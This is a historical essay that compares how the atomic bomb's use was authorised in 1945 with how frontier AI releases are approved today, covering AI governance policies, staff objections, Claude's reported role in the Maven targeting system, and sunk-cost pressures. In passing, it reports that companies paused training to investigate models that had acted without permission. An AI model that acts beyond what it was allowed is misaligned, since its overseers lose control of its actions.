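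### How far the scientists' objections got

The two best-known protests of that summer went through official channels. James Franck and Arthur Compton took the Franck Report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson, but they did not see him and left it with his office. In a covering note, Compton pointed out that the report did not discuss the lives that using the bomb might save. Harrison, Stimson's assistant, referred the question of a demonstration to the Scientific Panel, whose four members included Compton. It is unclear whether the other three had the report itself, or whether Stimson ever read it.

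The Franck Report received a hearing of sorts, since the Panel considered a demonstration before rejecting the idea. But the report was mainly a political argument about the world after the war. Harrison's referral turned it into a technical question about whether a demonstration would work, and the Panel's members admitted in their reply that they had no claim to special competence in political or military problems.

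Szilard circulated a first version of his petition in Chicago on 3 July, then toned it down to get more signatures. Several signers wanted it to go through official channels, and on 19 July Szilard gave the final version to Compton. Compton passed it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the date of the bombing order. Groves forwarded it to Stimson's office on 1 August, and it went no further.

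Accounts differ on why Szilard's petition did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. Truman's absence at Potsdam, the reason many give, cannot be the whole reason, because a courier got Groves's report on the Trinity test, dated 18 July, to him there in three days. Szilard's biographer William Lanouette blames Groves, who kept the petition for a week and released it only when he knew that the bomb was ready on Tinian. But the petition had already spent five days with Compton, and Stimson's office could still have sent it on before Hiroshima. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained in a memorandum of May 1946 that the office did not send it to the White House because doing so would have served no useful purpose. The proper authorities had already considered and settled the question, he wrote, and the scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel.

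Arneson was partly right. The Interim Committee had discussed and rejected both a warning and a demonstration. But it had never considered the surrender terms, which the petitioners wanted the United States to publish before using the bomb, and Truman had not heard the scientists' argument from anyone who believed it. A poll of 150 Chicago scientists accompanied the petition. The largest group, 46 per cent, favoured a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That phrase could describe anything from a blast over an empty harbour to the attack on Hiroshima, so an official who wanted to could count these scientists as supporters of the attack.

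The handling of the petition is better evidence of commitment than Groves's conduct, because Groves had so much to gain. Compton had some sympathy with the signers, and neither Nichols nor Arneson stood to win fame from the bombing. Each man did what his job required with the petition, but it never reached an official whose job included answering its argument. Even quick delivery might have changed nothing, since Truman would have read the petition at about the time the order went out, when nearly all his advisers disagreed with it.

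### Is this only delegation?

Delegation is normal in war, and a defender of the Army can fairly question whether Groves and Handy did anything unusual. Eisenhower, not Roosevelt, chose the day for the Normandy landings, using a weather forecast. No president approved each raid on Tokyo. An order that named its targets and left the timing to airmen was ordinary staff work, and denying them that choice might have been dangerous in a campaign that depended on clear skies. Superiors also kept the power to intervene, as Stimson did over Kyoto and Truman on 10 August.

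Much of this is right, and it rules out the idea that the Army used the bomb without authority. The reply is nearly complete for Hiroshima, since Stimson and Marshall approved the order knowing what the weapon was, and nobody disobeyed them. Krasner's objection also holds here, because Truman had appointed a personal representative to the Interim Committee and could have demanded any paper he wanted.

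The reply is weaker for Nagasaki. Leaders can delegate safely when the later acts resemble the ones they had in mind when they gave permission. In July nobody had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, and Stimson, at least, did not think it was an ordinary weapon. A sentence telling Spaatz to report after the first attack and await instructions would have delayed the second by a day or two at most. Marshall wrote almost exactly that sentence by hand on 10 August. Officials already required Washington to clear every news story, so they knew how to reserve a matter when they thought it important enough. The overrides also depended on luck, as when Stimson learned about Kyoto because he happened to ask.

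Standing authorisation is the best-supported mechanism in this history, and it explains the second bombing much better than the first. Control of information mattered most to how officials understood the target. The treatment of dissent is well documented but probably made the least difference to the outcome.

### Who can stop an AI release

AI companies have written down who approves a frontier model, which the Manhattan Project never did for the use of the bomb. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then make the decision. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.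 The board and the Trust must approve a report beforehand only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can also ask for more testing before a release, but the leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it still based its approach on this framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, writes that the board committee "supposedly" has an effective right to halt a release. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework likewise left approval to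 the company's own governance bodies.

In all three companies, the people who answer for a model's commercial success can overrule the people who assess its dangers. This is not necessarily a fault, since somebody has to weigh commercial success against danger, and chief executives do sometimes hold models back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive paused general releases of new frontier models in November. But a board that hears about a decision afterwards is in much the same position as Truman, who could have stopped the bombing at any time if something had prompted him to.

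OpenAI's history suggests that a board's formal power may achieve little without information. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter. The company had regarded it as a modest research preview of technology that developers could already use, so perhaps nobody thought the board needed to be asked. A year later the board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over his candour rather than any one release. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them held shares they were about to sell, and such ties between careers and a course of action make an organisation hard to redirect.

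One approval can cover many later acts here as well. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model, and it may assess similar models together. When it starts using a model internally between reports, it assesses in the next one whether that decision seems reasonable in retrospect. This somewhat resembles the July order, but with two safeguards the order lacked. A significantly more capable model requires a new published analysis when it goes on general release, and within 30 days if the company uses it internally and judges that it could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. No rule in 1945 required a new review after the first bomb, even though that bomb changed what everyone knew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, also has a section on review before internal deployment. The company itself, however, judges whether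 a model is different enough to require a new analysis, which is a weakness.

### Staff who object

Objectors at AI companies have more ways to be heard than Szilard had, though some of these are recent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on this, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements.

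Anthropic's policy now rules out contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March Anthropic (2026) announced that it had also given staff a way to ask informally about possible violations. The Chicago scientists had no such channel for bypassing the official responsible. Anthropic's channel covers breaches of the policy, however, so an employee who thinks a permitted release is a mistake has no breach to report.

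The largest recent protest was public. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." Two senior colleagues backed parts of his case while still working at Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

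These objections were heard. Nolan links the growing concern to steps by both companies to pause some training while they investigated models that had acted without permission. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which chief executives then added to by calling for a slowdown themselves. Yet OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Coxon's description of Anthropic also resembles commitment through a mission. He thought that staff understood the dangers well but kept going because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

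The parallel with Szilard is only partial, because Coxon and the signers of the July letter objected to the direction of the whole industry, whereas Szilard's petition concerned a finished weapon and an attack a few weeks away. The public record contains little about employees who opposed a particular release or what became of their objections. In August 2026, OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may have made such objections harder to organise. Goryachev writes on a personal site that senior staff in other teams still carry out the tests. If so, OpenAI still has the expertise but no longer has a single team responsible for objecting to a release.

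### Claude in the Maven system

When a military uses AI, standing permission becomes a question for people outside the company. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Investigators from human rights groups and news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk.

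American commanders chose targets in the Iran campaign with the help of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the system uses Anthropic's model Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The Pentagon was by then in open dispute with Anthropic, but OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* notes that the Pentagon could find Claude hard to give up even while cutting ties with the company.

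Anthropic says the use did not violate its policies. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing" and said the company had no access to how the military used its models. He said the principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had obeyed it. The Next Web objects that he cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle if he does not know how it used the models. This seems plainly correct, and Amodei could say at most that the rules required a human decision.

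Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews that "our stack" runs the models (*Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*, 2026). Karp said the Pentagon had no plans to use them on Americans at home. But he wanted the military to have "wide license" to use AI against foreign enemies, because those enemies would use it too. He was arguing about military use in general, not the strike on the school.

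The Pentagon, which has said least, promised a thorough inquiry in March but had not released the findings by late November. The public knows of them through officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays their account that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was stating his belief that a human made the final call, not a finding.

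Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether Claude had any part in selecting the school. Maven contains other tools, and an outdated entry in a target database could have misled both people and software. Who reviewed the target, and how closely, is also unknown. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned in June that the system could weaken human judgement: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

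The case is a poor parallel to Groves and Stimson, because Stimson had authority over the target but lacked the facts, while Anthropic had no more authority over targets in Iran than the companies that ran the uranium plants had over Hiroshima. It more closely resembles the July order, because a supplier agrees to terms once and every later use within those terms goes ahead without a further decision on its part. The Pentagon reportedly wanted the terms to cover "all lawful purposes," a phrase quoted in *Anthropic CEO Says Company Unaware of How Claude Was Used*. Anthropic held out for two exceptions, but neither covered the bombing of targets that were picked with Claude's help and approved by an officer.

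Even asking about a particular operation seems to have been contentious. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, alleged that Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Palantir had passed this on. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with any partner beyond routine technical matters, which would mean it never asked. If Michael is right, the Pentagon treated a supplier's question as a provocation. Either way, Anthropic would not have found out about Minab. Secrecy about military operations is normal, and no army would let a contractor approve its targets one by one. But a supplier could ask for a report after a disaster. If the Pentagon's unpublished review records who checked the school's entry and what Maven had shown them, it would establish more about what happened than Anthropic has been able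 to.

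## Sunk costs: money already spent as a reason to go ahead

By the time the Manhattan Project had a bomb, it had spent close to $2 billion, and the officials in charge expected to have to account for the money. Some historians think this made the bomb's use almost inevitable. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, summarises their view that after a project had used so much money and so many scarce wartime resources, nobody could reasonably have expected the government to leave a decisive new weapon unused.

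A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Economists consider it a mistake to go ahead because of a sunk cost, but past spending can also affect a choice without anyone making a mistake. Anyone who attributes the bombing of Hiroshima to the money spent developing the bomb has to explain how that spending affected the choice to use it.

### Why past spending should cancel out

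Suppose a government has spent a sum S on a weapon. Using it would bring a benefit B and a further cost C, both still in the future. If the government uses the weapon, it ends up with B − C − S. If it leaves the weapon unused, it ends up with −S. The gain from going ahead is the difference:

(B − C − S) − (−S) = B − C

The government should go ahead only if the expected benefits exceed the remaining costs, whether it has already spent two dollars or two billion. The sunk-cost fallacy is counting the money already spent as a reason to go ahead, usually because stopping feels like waste.

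Three other things can look like the sunk cost fallacy. One is that a finished weapon costs little to use. Before building a weapon, a government should compare its benefit with the cost of building and using it. Once the weapon is built, only the cost of using it remains, so a government can be right to use a weapon that it was wrong to build. However, it has to count the people killed and any arms race that follows, as well as the cost of fuel and aircrew. Szilard's main complaint in 1945 was that officials were leaving out the arms race.

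Past spending can also create accountability pressure, the expectation of having to justify that spending to a legislature, investors or the public. If a legislature will hold an inquiry or cut a budget when it finds that the money produced nothing, stopping carries a future penalty, P(S), which probably grows with the amount spent. Going ahead is then worthwhile if B + P(S) is greater than C.

Finally, someone who doesn't know B may reasonably guess that it is large if well-informed people were willing to spend a fortune on the weapon. This inference is sound only while those people know more than the person deciding. Once a test has measured what the weapon can do, the amount spent adds very little information.

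Suppose an agency has spent $100 million on a machine, and running it would cost another $10 million and bring benefits worth $6 million. An official who runs it to avoid wasting the $100 million is acting irrationally, because this increases the loss to $104 million. But if the legislature would cut the agency's budget by $7 million for leaving the machine idle, running it would lose $4 million and save $7 million, leaving the agency $3 million ahead. The official might still talk about avoiding waste, but would now be acting out of self-interest. The public would still be $4 million worse off, because the legislature could have spent the $7 million on something else.

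Showing the first official the arithmetic might help prevent the outcome, but the second has already done it and will only behave differently if the legislature changes what it punishes.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested these effects mostly with invented business decisions. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They all then learned how the chosen division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million, compared with roughly $9 million in the other conditions. Since the first $10 million was the same for everyone, the experiment is better evidence about people justifying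 their own bad choices than about the effect of how much had been spent.

Fox and Staw (1979), in *The Trapped Administrator*, tested something closer to the penalty P(S). Students played administrators, some with insecure jobs and a board that disliked their policy. These students put more into the failing policy than students with secure jobs did.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90 per cent complete, 41 of 48 people chose to spend the last of the research money on finishing it. When nothing had been spent, only 10 of 60 chose to spend the same amount on such a plane. But the first project was also nearly done, so the cheap-to-finish effect could explain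 the difference. In 1993, Conlon and Garland varied the money spent and the degree of completion separately, and found that people's choices depended on completion.

Arkes and Blumer's field study avoids this problem. They randomly charged the first 60 people who bought season tickets at Ohio University's theatre in 1982 either the full $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used an average of 4.1 tickets, and those in each discount group used about 3.3. Keener playgoers had not chosen to pay more, and there was no penalty for staying at home, so the signal and penalty explanations don't apply. But the sample was small, and the gap largely closed in the second half of the season.

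Later results are mixed. In the replication project *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples how likely they would be to attend a football game on a freezing day. People who imagined having paid for the ticket said they were more likely to go than people who imagined getting it free, a small but reliable effect of about three-tenths of a standard deviation. The effect has been harder to find with real purchases. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold water purifier to about a thousand households in Zambia at randomly varied prices and found no consistent sign that paying more made people use it more. Ketel and colleagues (2016) gave Dutch students random discounts on extra tutorials and found little effect on attendance overall.

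Some people sometimes act on sunk costs, but the effect is not strong enough to assume it influenced officials in 1945. A student deciding alone in a few minutes is also a poor model for officials who argued in committees for months and answered to Congress. Evidence that sunk costs influenced them has to come from what they wrote and did.

### What officials feared from Congress

At first, fear of having to explain wasted money slowed the American bomb project. In June 1940 the chairman of the government's Uranium Committee opened a meeting of a new group of scientific advisers by telling them that the group would dissolve when the meeting ended. Szilard, who was there, recalled that the sums under discussion were about half a million dollars. If the government spent that much and the chain reaction proved impossible, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that some of the advisers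 were foreigners or recent citizens. By Szilard's account, the work stood still for six months. When he began working under a government contract that November, his salary was kept low, at $4,000 a year, in case the project came to nothing.

Pressure to account for spending therefore worked against the bomb while little money would be lost by stopping. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December 1942 after a report that itemised $500 million, about a quarter of what the government eventually invested. By then the sums were large enough that an official who wanted to avoid blame for waste had good reason to want a working bomb.

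The War Department also hid the bomb project from nearly all of Congress. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how Congress approved $800 million for the bomb in 1944 under the heading of "expediting production." Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it. The secrecy got the money approved, but it meant that hundreds of legislators would learn after the war what they had paid for.

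As a senator, Truman led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and he wanted to inspect the plant in Washington State. After the War Department turned him away, he told Stimson in a March 1944 letter, quoted by Makhijani, that the responsibility for any waste "rests squarely on the War Department." Jack Madigan, a department official, said in a status report that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and if it failed Congress "won't investigate anything else."

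The most persistent critic was Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who toured military sites at his own expense. On 23 February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that scientists had apparently sold Roosevelt the idea of "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the material would supposedly keep Berlin burning for a year. Wellerstein reports in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Engel threatened to eliminate the project's budget and make the rumours public unless somebody told him what the project was.

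Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, went with Groves and Madigan to see Engel and two friendlier congressmen the next day. His report to Stimson, the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), describes "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over a project that had 120,000 workers and had already cost $1.2 billion. Engel told the visitors he would demand an investigation. Patterson answered with the signal argument, saying that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other highly qualified men backed it and some of the country's most capable companies were running the work.

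Patterson needed a decision from Stimson within two days because a spending bill was about to reach the House floor. He proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, housing and roads, and suggested that a few discreet legislators visit the main plants. Engel eventually went to Oak Ridge with a handful of colleagues. Groves wrote that they were impressed enough to ask whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value. If the story is even roughly true, Engel, who had been the most threatening critic in Congress, was no longer much of a threat.

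Byrnes, who was then running Roosevelt's Office of War Mobilization, wrote to the president on 3 March, six days after Patterson's memorandum, that if the project proved a failure it would face "relentless investigation and criticism." The quoted words concern a project that fails, and a working bomb kept in storage has not failed in that sense, though Makhijani takes them as evidence that Byrnes feared political trouble if the bombs were not "produced and used". In the same memorandum Byrnes observed that even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than concede its failure, which is close to the behaviour that Staw later studied, and he proposed a review by outsiders to guard against it. Stimson thought one such request "rather silly" and answered it with a list of the scientists at work, including four Nobel prizewinners.

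Byrnes made his better-known remark in late May, when Szilard and two colleagues visited him at home in South Carolina. Szilard argued that the government should not reveal the bomb, whether by using or testing it, before deciding how to handle the world after the war. Byrnes replied that the country had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. He then asked how anyone would persuade Congress to pay for atomic research without showing results for the money already spent.

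Szilard gave this account many years later, and he had left the meeting deeply depressed by Byrnes, so he was not a neutral witness. Yet he treated this part of the conversation fairly. He wrote that he had seen Byrnes's point at the time, and even more clearly in retrospect, because a government with a secret bomb would have felt no pressure to make policy for it. He was appalled by a different argument, that "rattling the bomb" might make Russia more manageable.

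Byrnes was answering a proposal to keep the bomb secret. His reply is a reason to show Congress a result, but not obviously a reason to use the bomb on a city. The explosion in New Mexico on 16 July was a result, and the government could have announced it and invited the appropriations committees to see the crater. Byrnes's biographer David Robertson, whom Makhijani quotes, does say that Byrnes wanted the bomb used quickly to "show results", but Byrnes had several other reasons, including the Soviet Union.

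### Did the money move the people in charge?

Ord calls the argument about Congress "a terrible reason" that should have played no part in the deliberations. Ord sees it as a sunk-cost fallacy, vanity or, at best, dropping atomic bombs on civilians to win votes. The moral judgement seems right to me, but Ord's account of the mistake is incomplete. Ord quotes Byrnes's remark about the two billion dollars but leaves out the question about research money that followed it. Unlike the money already spent, the loss of future funds was a real consequence to consider. Giving it more than negligible weight against the lives of the people in the target cities would still have been monstrous, even though it involved no sunk-cost fallacy.

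Wellerstein considered whether this pressure influenced the outcome when he replied to a reader of his 2013 essay who was surprised that historians had left out the cost of the bomb. He thought accountability was a big part of Groves's personal motivation, though he doubted it was the main part, and he wrote that it "doesn't really explain Stimson or Truman."

Groves certainly felt pressure from the money being spent, though the pressure he described was to finish the bomb rather than to drop it. In an interview with the writer Stephane Groueff, kept by the Nuclear Museum, he said that large sums changed the scientists' attitude. Talking about getting $10 million if the research went well was different from hearing that the government was now spending $100 million on what they thought they could do. He contrasted them with researchers at the University of Virginia, who kept academic hours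 and took vacations.

The evidence suggests that the money already spent did not sway Truman. As a senator he had gone after the project for waste, so Groves had reason to be nervous when he briefed the new president on 25 April. To his relief, Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent," according to the documents for Wellerstein's later book. In the memorandum Groves brought to the meeting, the case for the bomb rested on its future benefits, which were a shorter war and savings in American lives and money. Truman had built his reputation on fighting waste, so if the spending had worried him, that meeting was the obvious place to bring it up, even though an official might leave such an embarrassing motive out of a formal paper.

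Wellerstein's remark oversimplifies Stimson's case. Stimson had personally asked congressional leaders for the money and had refused to let Truman's committee in. After the Trinity test, according to his assistant Harvey Bundy, he said that he had been responsible for spending two billion dollars and that, now it had succeeded, "I shall not be sent to prison in Fort Leavenworth." He was joking, but probably about a real worry, which the test had relieved. If fear of an inquiry had been pushing him towards using the bomb, that pressure should have weakened on 16 July, three weeks before Hiroshima.

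Some people argue that the second bomb followed so quickly because officials had to account for the money spent. Groves had two expensive production lines to justify, one for uranium and one for plutonium, and he insisted on dropping a bomb of each type. The timing fits this explanation less well, because the Trinity test had already proved the plutonium bomb, and planners on Tinian moved the Nagasaki mission forward by two days because of the weather forecast.

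Leaders had a stronger reason than wasted money to fear an inquiry into an unused bomb. If the United States had invaded Japan and the public had then learned that Truman had kept a working atomic bomb in storage, the families of dead soldiers would have wanted to know why. The political penalty would have been just as severe if the bomb had cost $2 million, because it depended on B, the lives that people believed the bomb could save, and hardly at all on S, the money already spent.

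Pressure to account for the money spent probably helped get the bomb finished before the war ended, and it discouraged officials from slowing down. There is little sign that this pressure led them to use the bomb once it was finished, and no good evidence that anyone with authority over the attack committed the sunk-cost fallacy.

### What AI companies have spent, and what they still owe

AI companies have raised and borrowed far more than the Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. Much of that money is not sunk, and the part that is sunk should not affect decisions about release, despite the common claim that so much spending will force the companies to release whatever they build.

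The cost of training a finished model is sunk. A company that has spent several hundred million dollars on a training run cannot get that money back by releasing the model or by locking it away. Any revenue from a release is new money, which belongs in B. C is also low for the company by that stage, because serving each customer costs little compared with training. Much of the remaining cost may fall on other people, if the model helps someone do harm. A company that counts only its own costs will release too readily, but it would do so even if training had been free.

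Money spent on data centres is only partly a sunk cost. Meta's capital spending came to about $72 billion in 2025, mostly for servers, data centres and networks, and companies across the industry have spent more since. If Meta decided not to release a model, it could use the same chips to run an older one, train the next one or sort advertisements, or it could rent them out. Its sunk cost is the difference between what it paid and what the equipment is still worth, which grows quickly because chips age fast. By contrast, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were making material in the summer of 1945 that could only be used in a bomb.

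Much of the money in the headlines has not been spent. In November 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, and that he expected its revenue to reach an annual rate of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. Those commitments included a contract, reported by the Wall Street Journal in September, to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. Oracle also sold $18 billion of bonds in September to help pay for its expansion, so its lenders are relying partly on OpenAI's future customers.

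Some spending commitments are more binding than others. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion venture to build a data centre in Louisiana. Meta agreed to rent it for four years, after which it could extend the lease or leave, but it also guaranteed investors part of the site's value for the first sixteen years. The $27 billion total therefore doesn't show how much Meta would owe if its plans changed.

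For a single release, these future payments behave much like sunk costs. If a company must pay its landlord whether or not it releases a model, the rent cancels out of the comparison. It matters only if the company might not be able to pay. Suppose the company owes D next year and will have M without the release. If M is less than D, and revenue from the release would close the gap, then releasing the model also prevents a default. The cost of default enters the sum in the same place as the penalty P(S).

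This makes debt a more plausible source of pressure than past spending, though the pressure varies by company. Meta has a large advertising business that can cover its payments without revenue from any particular model. A company that depends on selling access to its models and has promised to pay far more than it earns is less able to delay a release. Debt can also make a risky release more attractive to a company's owners, because they keep most of the gain if it goes well but share the loss with lenders if it ruins the company.

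### Investors in place of Congress

For an AI developer, the nearest parallel to Byrnes's question about Congress is raising the next round of investment. A developer that needs more money next year has to show investors what last year's money produced. The new funding is a future benefit, as Byrnes's research funds were, so a company that takes it into account is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy. But the company can show results without a general release. Investors can look at test scores, try the model under a confidentiality agreement or see what a few selected customers do with it. Groves could have shown the appropriations committees the crater for the same purpose, but an AI company can arrange its demonstrations more easily.

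Investors sometimes make their funding depend on a deadline. When OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank in March 2025, the terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October. This is good evidence that investors can attach a financial penalty to a missed deadline, but the deadline was for a legal reorganisation. Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence for a model release, such as a loan agreement that requires a launch by a certain month or a board paper in which executives move a release forward to satisfy shareholders.

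In a few cases, heavy spending has not forced a release. Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model, known as Behemoth, in 2025 while spending more on data centres than ever before, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. A year later, in the pause that Eadicicco reported, Anthropic's chief executive held back general releases of new frontier models to improve safety. Both companies could afford to wait because they could still sell what they already had. In Meta's case, releasing a disappointing model might also have alarmed investors more than a delay did.

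These cases don't rule out less visible pressure. A company under financial strain might shorten its tests by a week, or interpret a doubtful result generously, without anyone mentioning a lender. This would be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial pressure, because companies without debts also want revenue, as do those that fear losing customers to a rival. A better test would compare developers with similar models and expected sales but very different debts, or follow one developer before and after it borrowed heavily. If the indebted developers consistently spent less time on safety testing, accountability to investors would be a good explanation. The companies hold most of the records needed for this comparison, including when they first planned each release.

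## Compressed deliberation: how little time the choices got

Officials who feel no pressure from past spending may still let a weapon be used because they never properly consider the alternative. Compressed deliberation means deciding with too little time, too little information or too few options. These shortages can occur separately, so a committee with a month to spare may still choose badly if nobody tells it what the weapon does or if it hears of only one way to use it.

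A quick decision can be a good one. Marshall can't have needed long to write on Groves's memo of 10 August that nobody was to release the third bomb without Truman's approval. But by then he knew that the first two bombs had worked, and he had an obvious alternative.

Compressed deliberation also differs from groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made popular in 1972. In groupthink, members of a close group want to agree so much that they stop testing their own ideas. More time helps people who ran out of it, but it may not help a group like this. The Interim Committee doesn't fit the description well, since its members first met on 9 May 1945 and one of them, Bard, dissented in writing within two months.

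### Forty-five minutes with the president

On 24 April 1945, Stimson asked to see Truman "as soon as possible on a highly secret matter" (Stimson, 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). He had mentioned the matter shortly after Truman took office but not pressed it because of the strain the new president was under. They met the next day, and Groves came in by a back door to avoid reporters.

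Groves and Stimson brought 26 pages between them to a meeting of 45 minutes at most, which left less than two minutes a page even without questions. More than a decade later, Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Stimson replied that they couldn't be more concise because it was a big project. Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone digesting so much new and surprising material in that time.

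The meeting's subject probably mattered more than its length. According to an official U.S. Army history (1957), it dealt largely with the bomb's political and diplomatic consequences, rather than when, how or whether to use it. Stimson's last conversation with Roosevelt about the bomb, on 15 March, had been much the same. Stimson proposed a committee to consider the open questions, and Truman agreed. This was a sensible response to a short meeting, provided that the committee considered whether to use the bomb. It still had time to do so, because the bombing of Hiroshima was 103 days away.

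### The lunch and the Scientific Panel

The Interim Committee met on 31 May from 10:00 to 1:15 and from 2:15 to 4:15, with an hour for lunch. During lunch, according to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*, the group discussed and rejected Lawrence's idea of a harmless demonstration. Malloy adds that Oppenheimer and Groves insisted the only way to demonstrate the bomb was "to attack a real target of built-up structures." The conversation continued into the afternoon session, which opened with a long discussion of targets. The group may therefore have discussed the idea for somewhat more than an hour, but there is no sign that anyone had prepared a demonstration plan for the others to examine.

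The scientists' formal answer came quickly too. The Scientific Panel signed its reply on 16 June, four days after the Franck Report reached Stimson's office. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) has only three numbered paragraphs. In the first, the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and asking how they could all cooperate. In the second, it acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed about a demonstration, but sided with those who wanted immediate use to save American lives, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

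In the third paragraph, the panel disclaimed political and military expertise, which considerably weakens the second paragraph. Physicists could predict the size of an explosion, but whether it would end the war depended on how the Japanese government reacted. Oppenheimer later said the panel hadn't known whether the Japanese would surrender by other means or whether an invasion was inevitable. Someone who knew Japanese politics would have helped the panel more than another week of deliberation.

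### Were the objections to a demonstration sound?

The first objection to a warning or demonstration was that the bomb might not work. Stimson later wrote that nothing would have done more damage than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." In June this fear was reasonable, because nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion. The Trinity test should have reduced it but not eliminated it. *The Test* (Groves, 1945) points out that the device had stood on a 100-foot steel tower rather than falling from an aircraft. The Americans could also have avoided embarrassment by exploding a bomb unannounced and telling the Japanese afterwards what they had seen.

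Byrnes worried that the Japanese would move American prisoners into the area, and others worried that they would shoot down the plane. Both are good objections to naming a place in Japan beforehand, but they don't apply to the Franck Report's proposal to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. Attacking without warning didn't keep prisoners safe either, since about a dozen captured American airmen died at Hiroshima.

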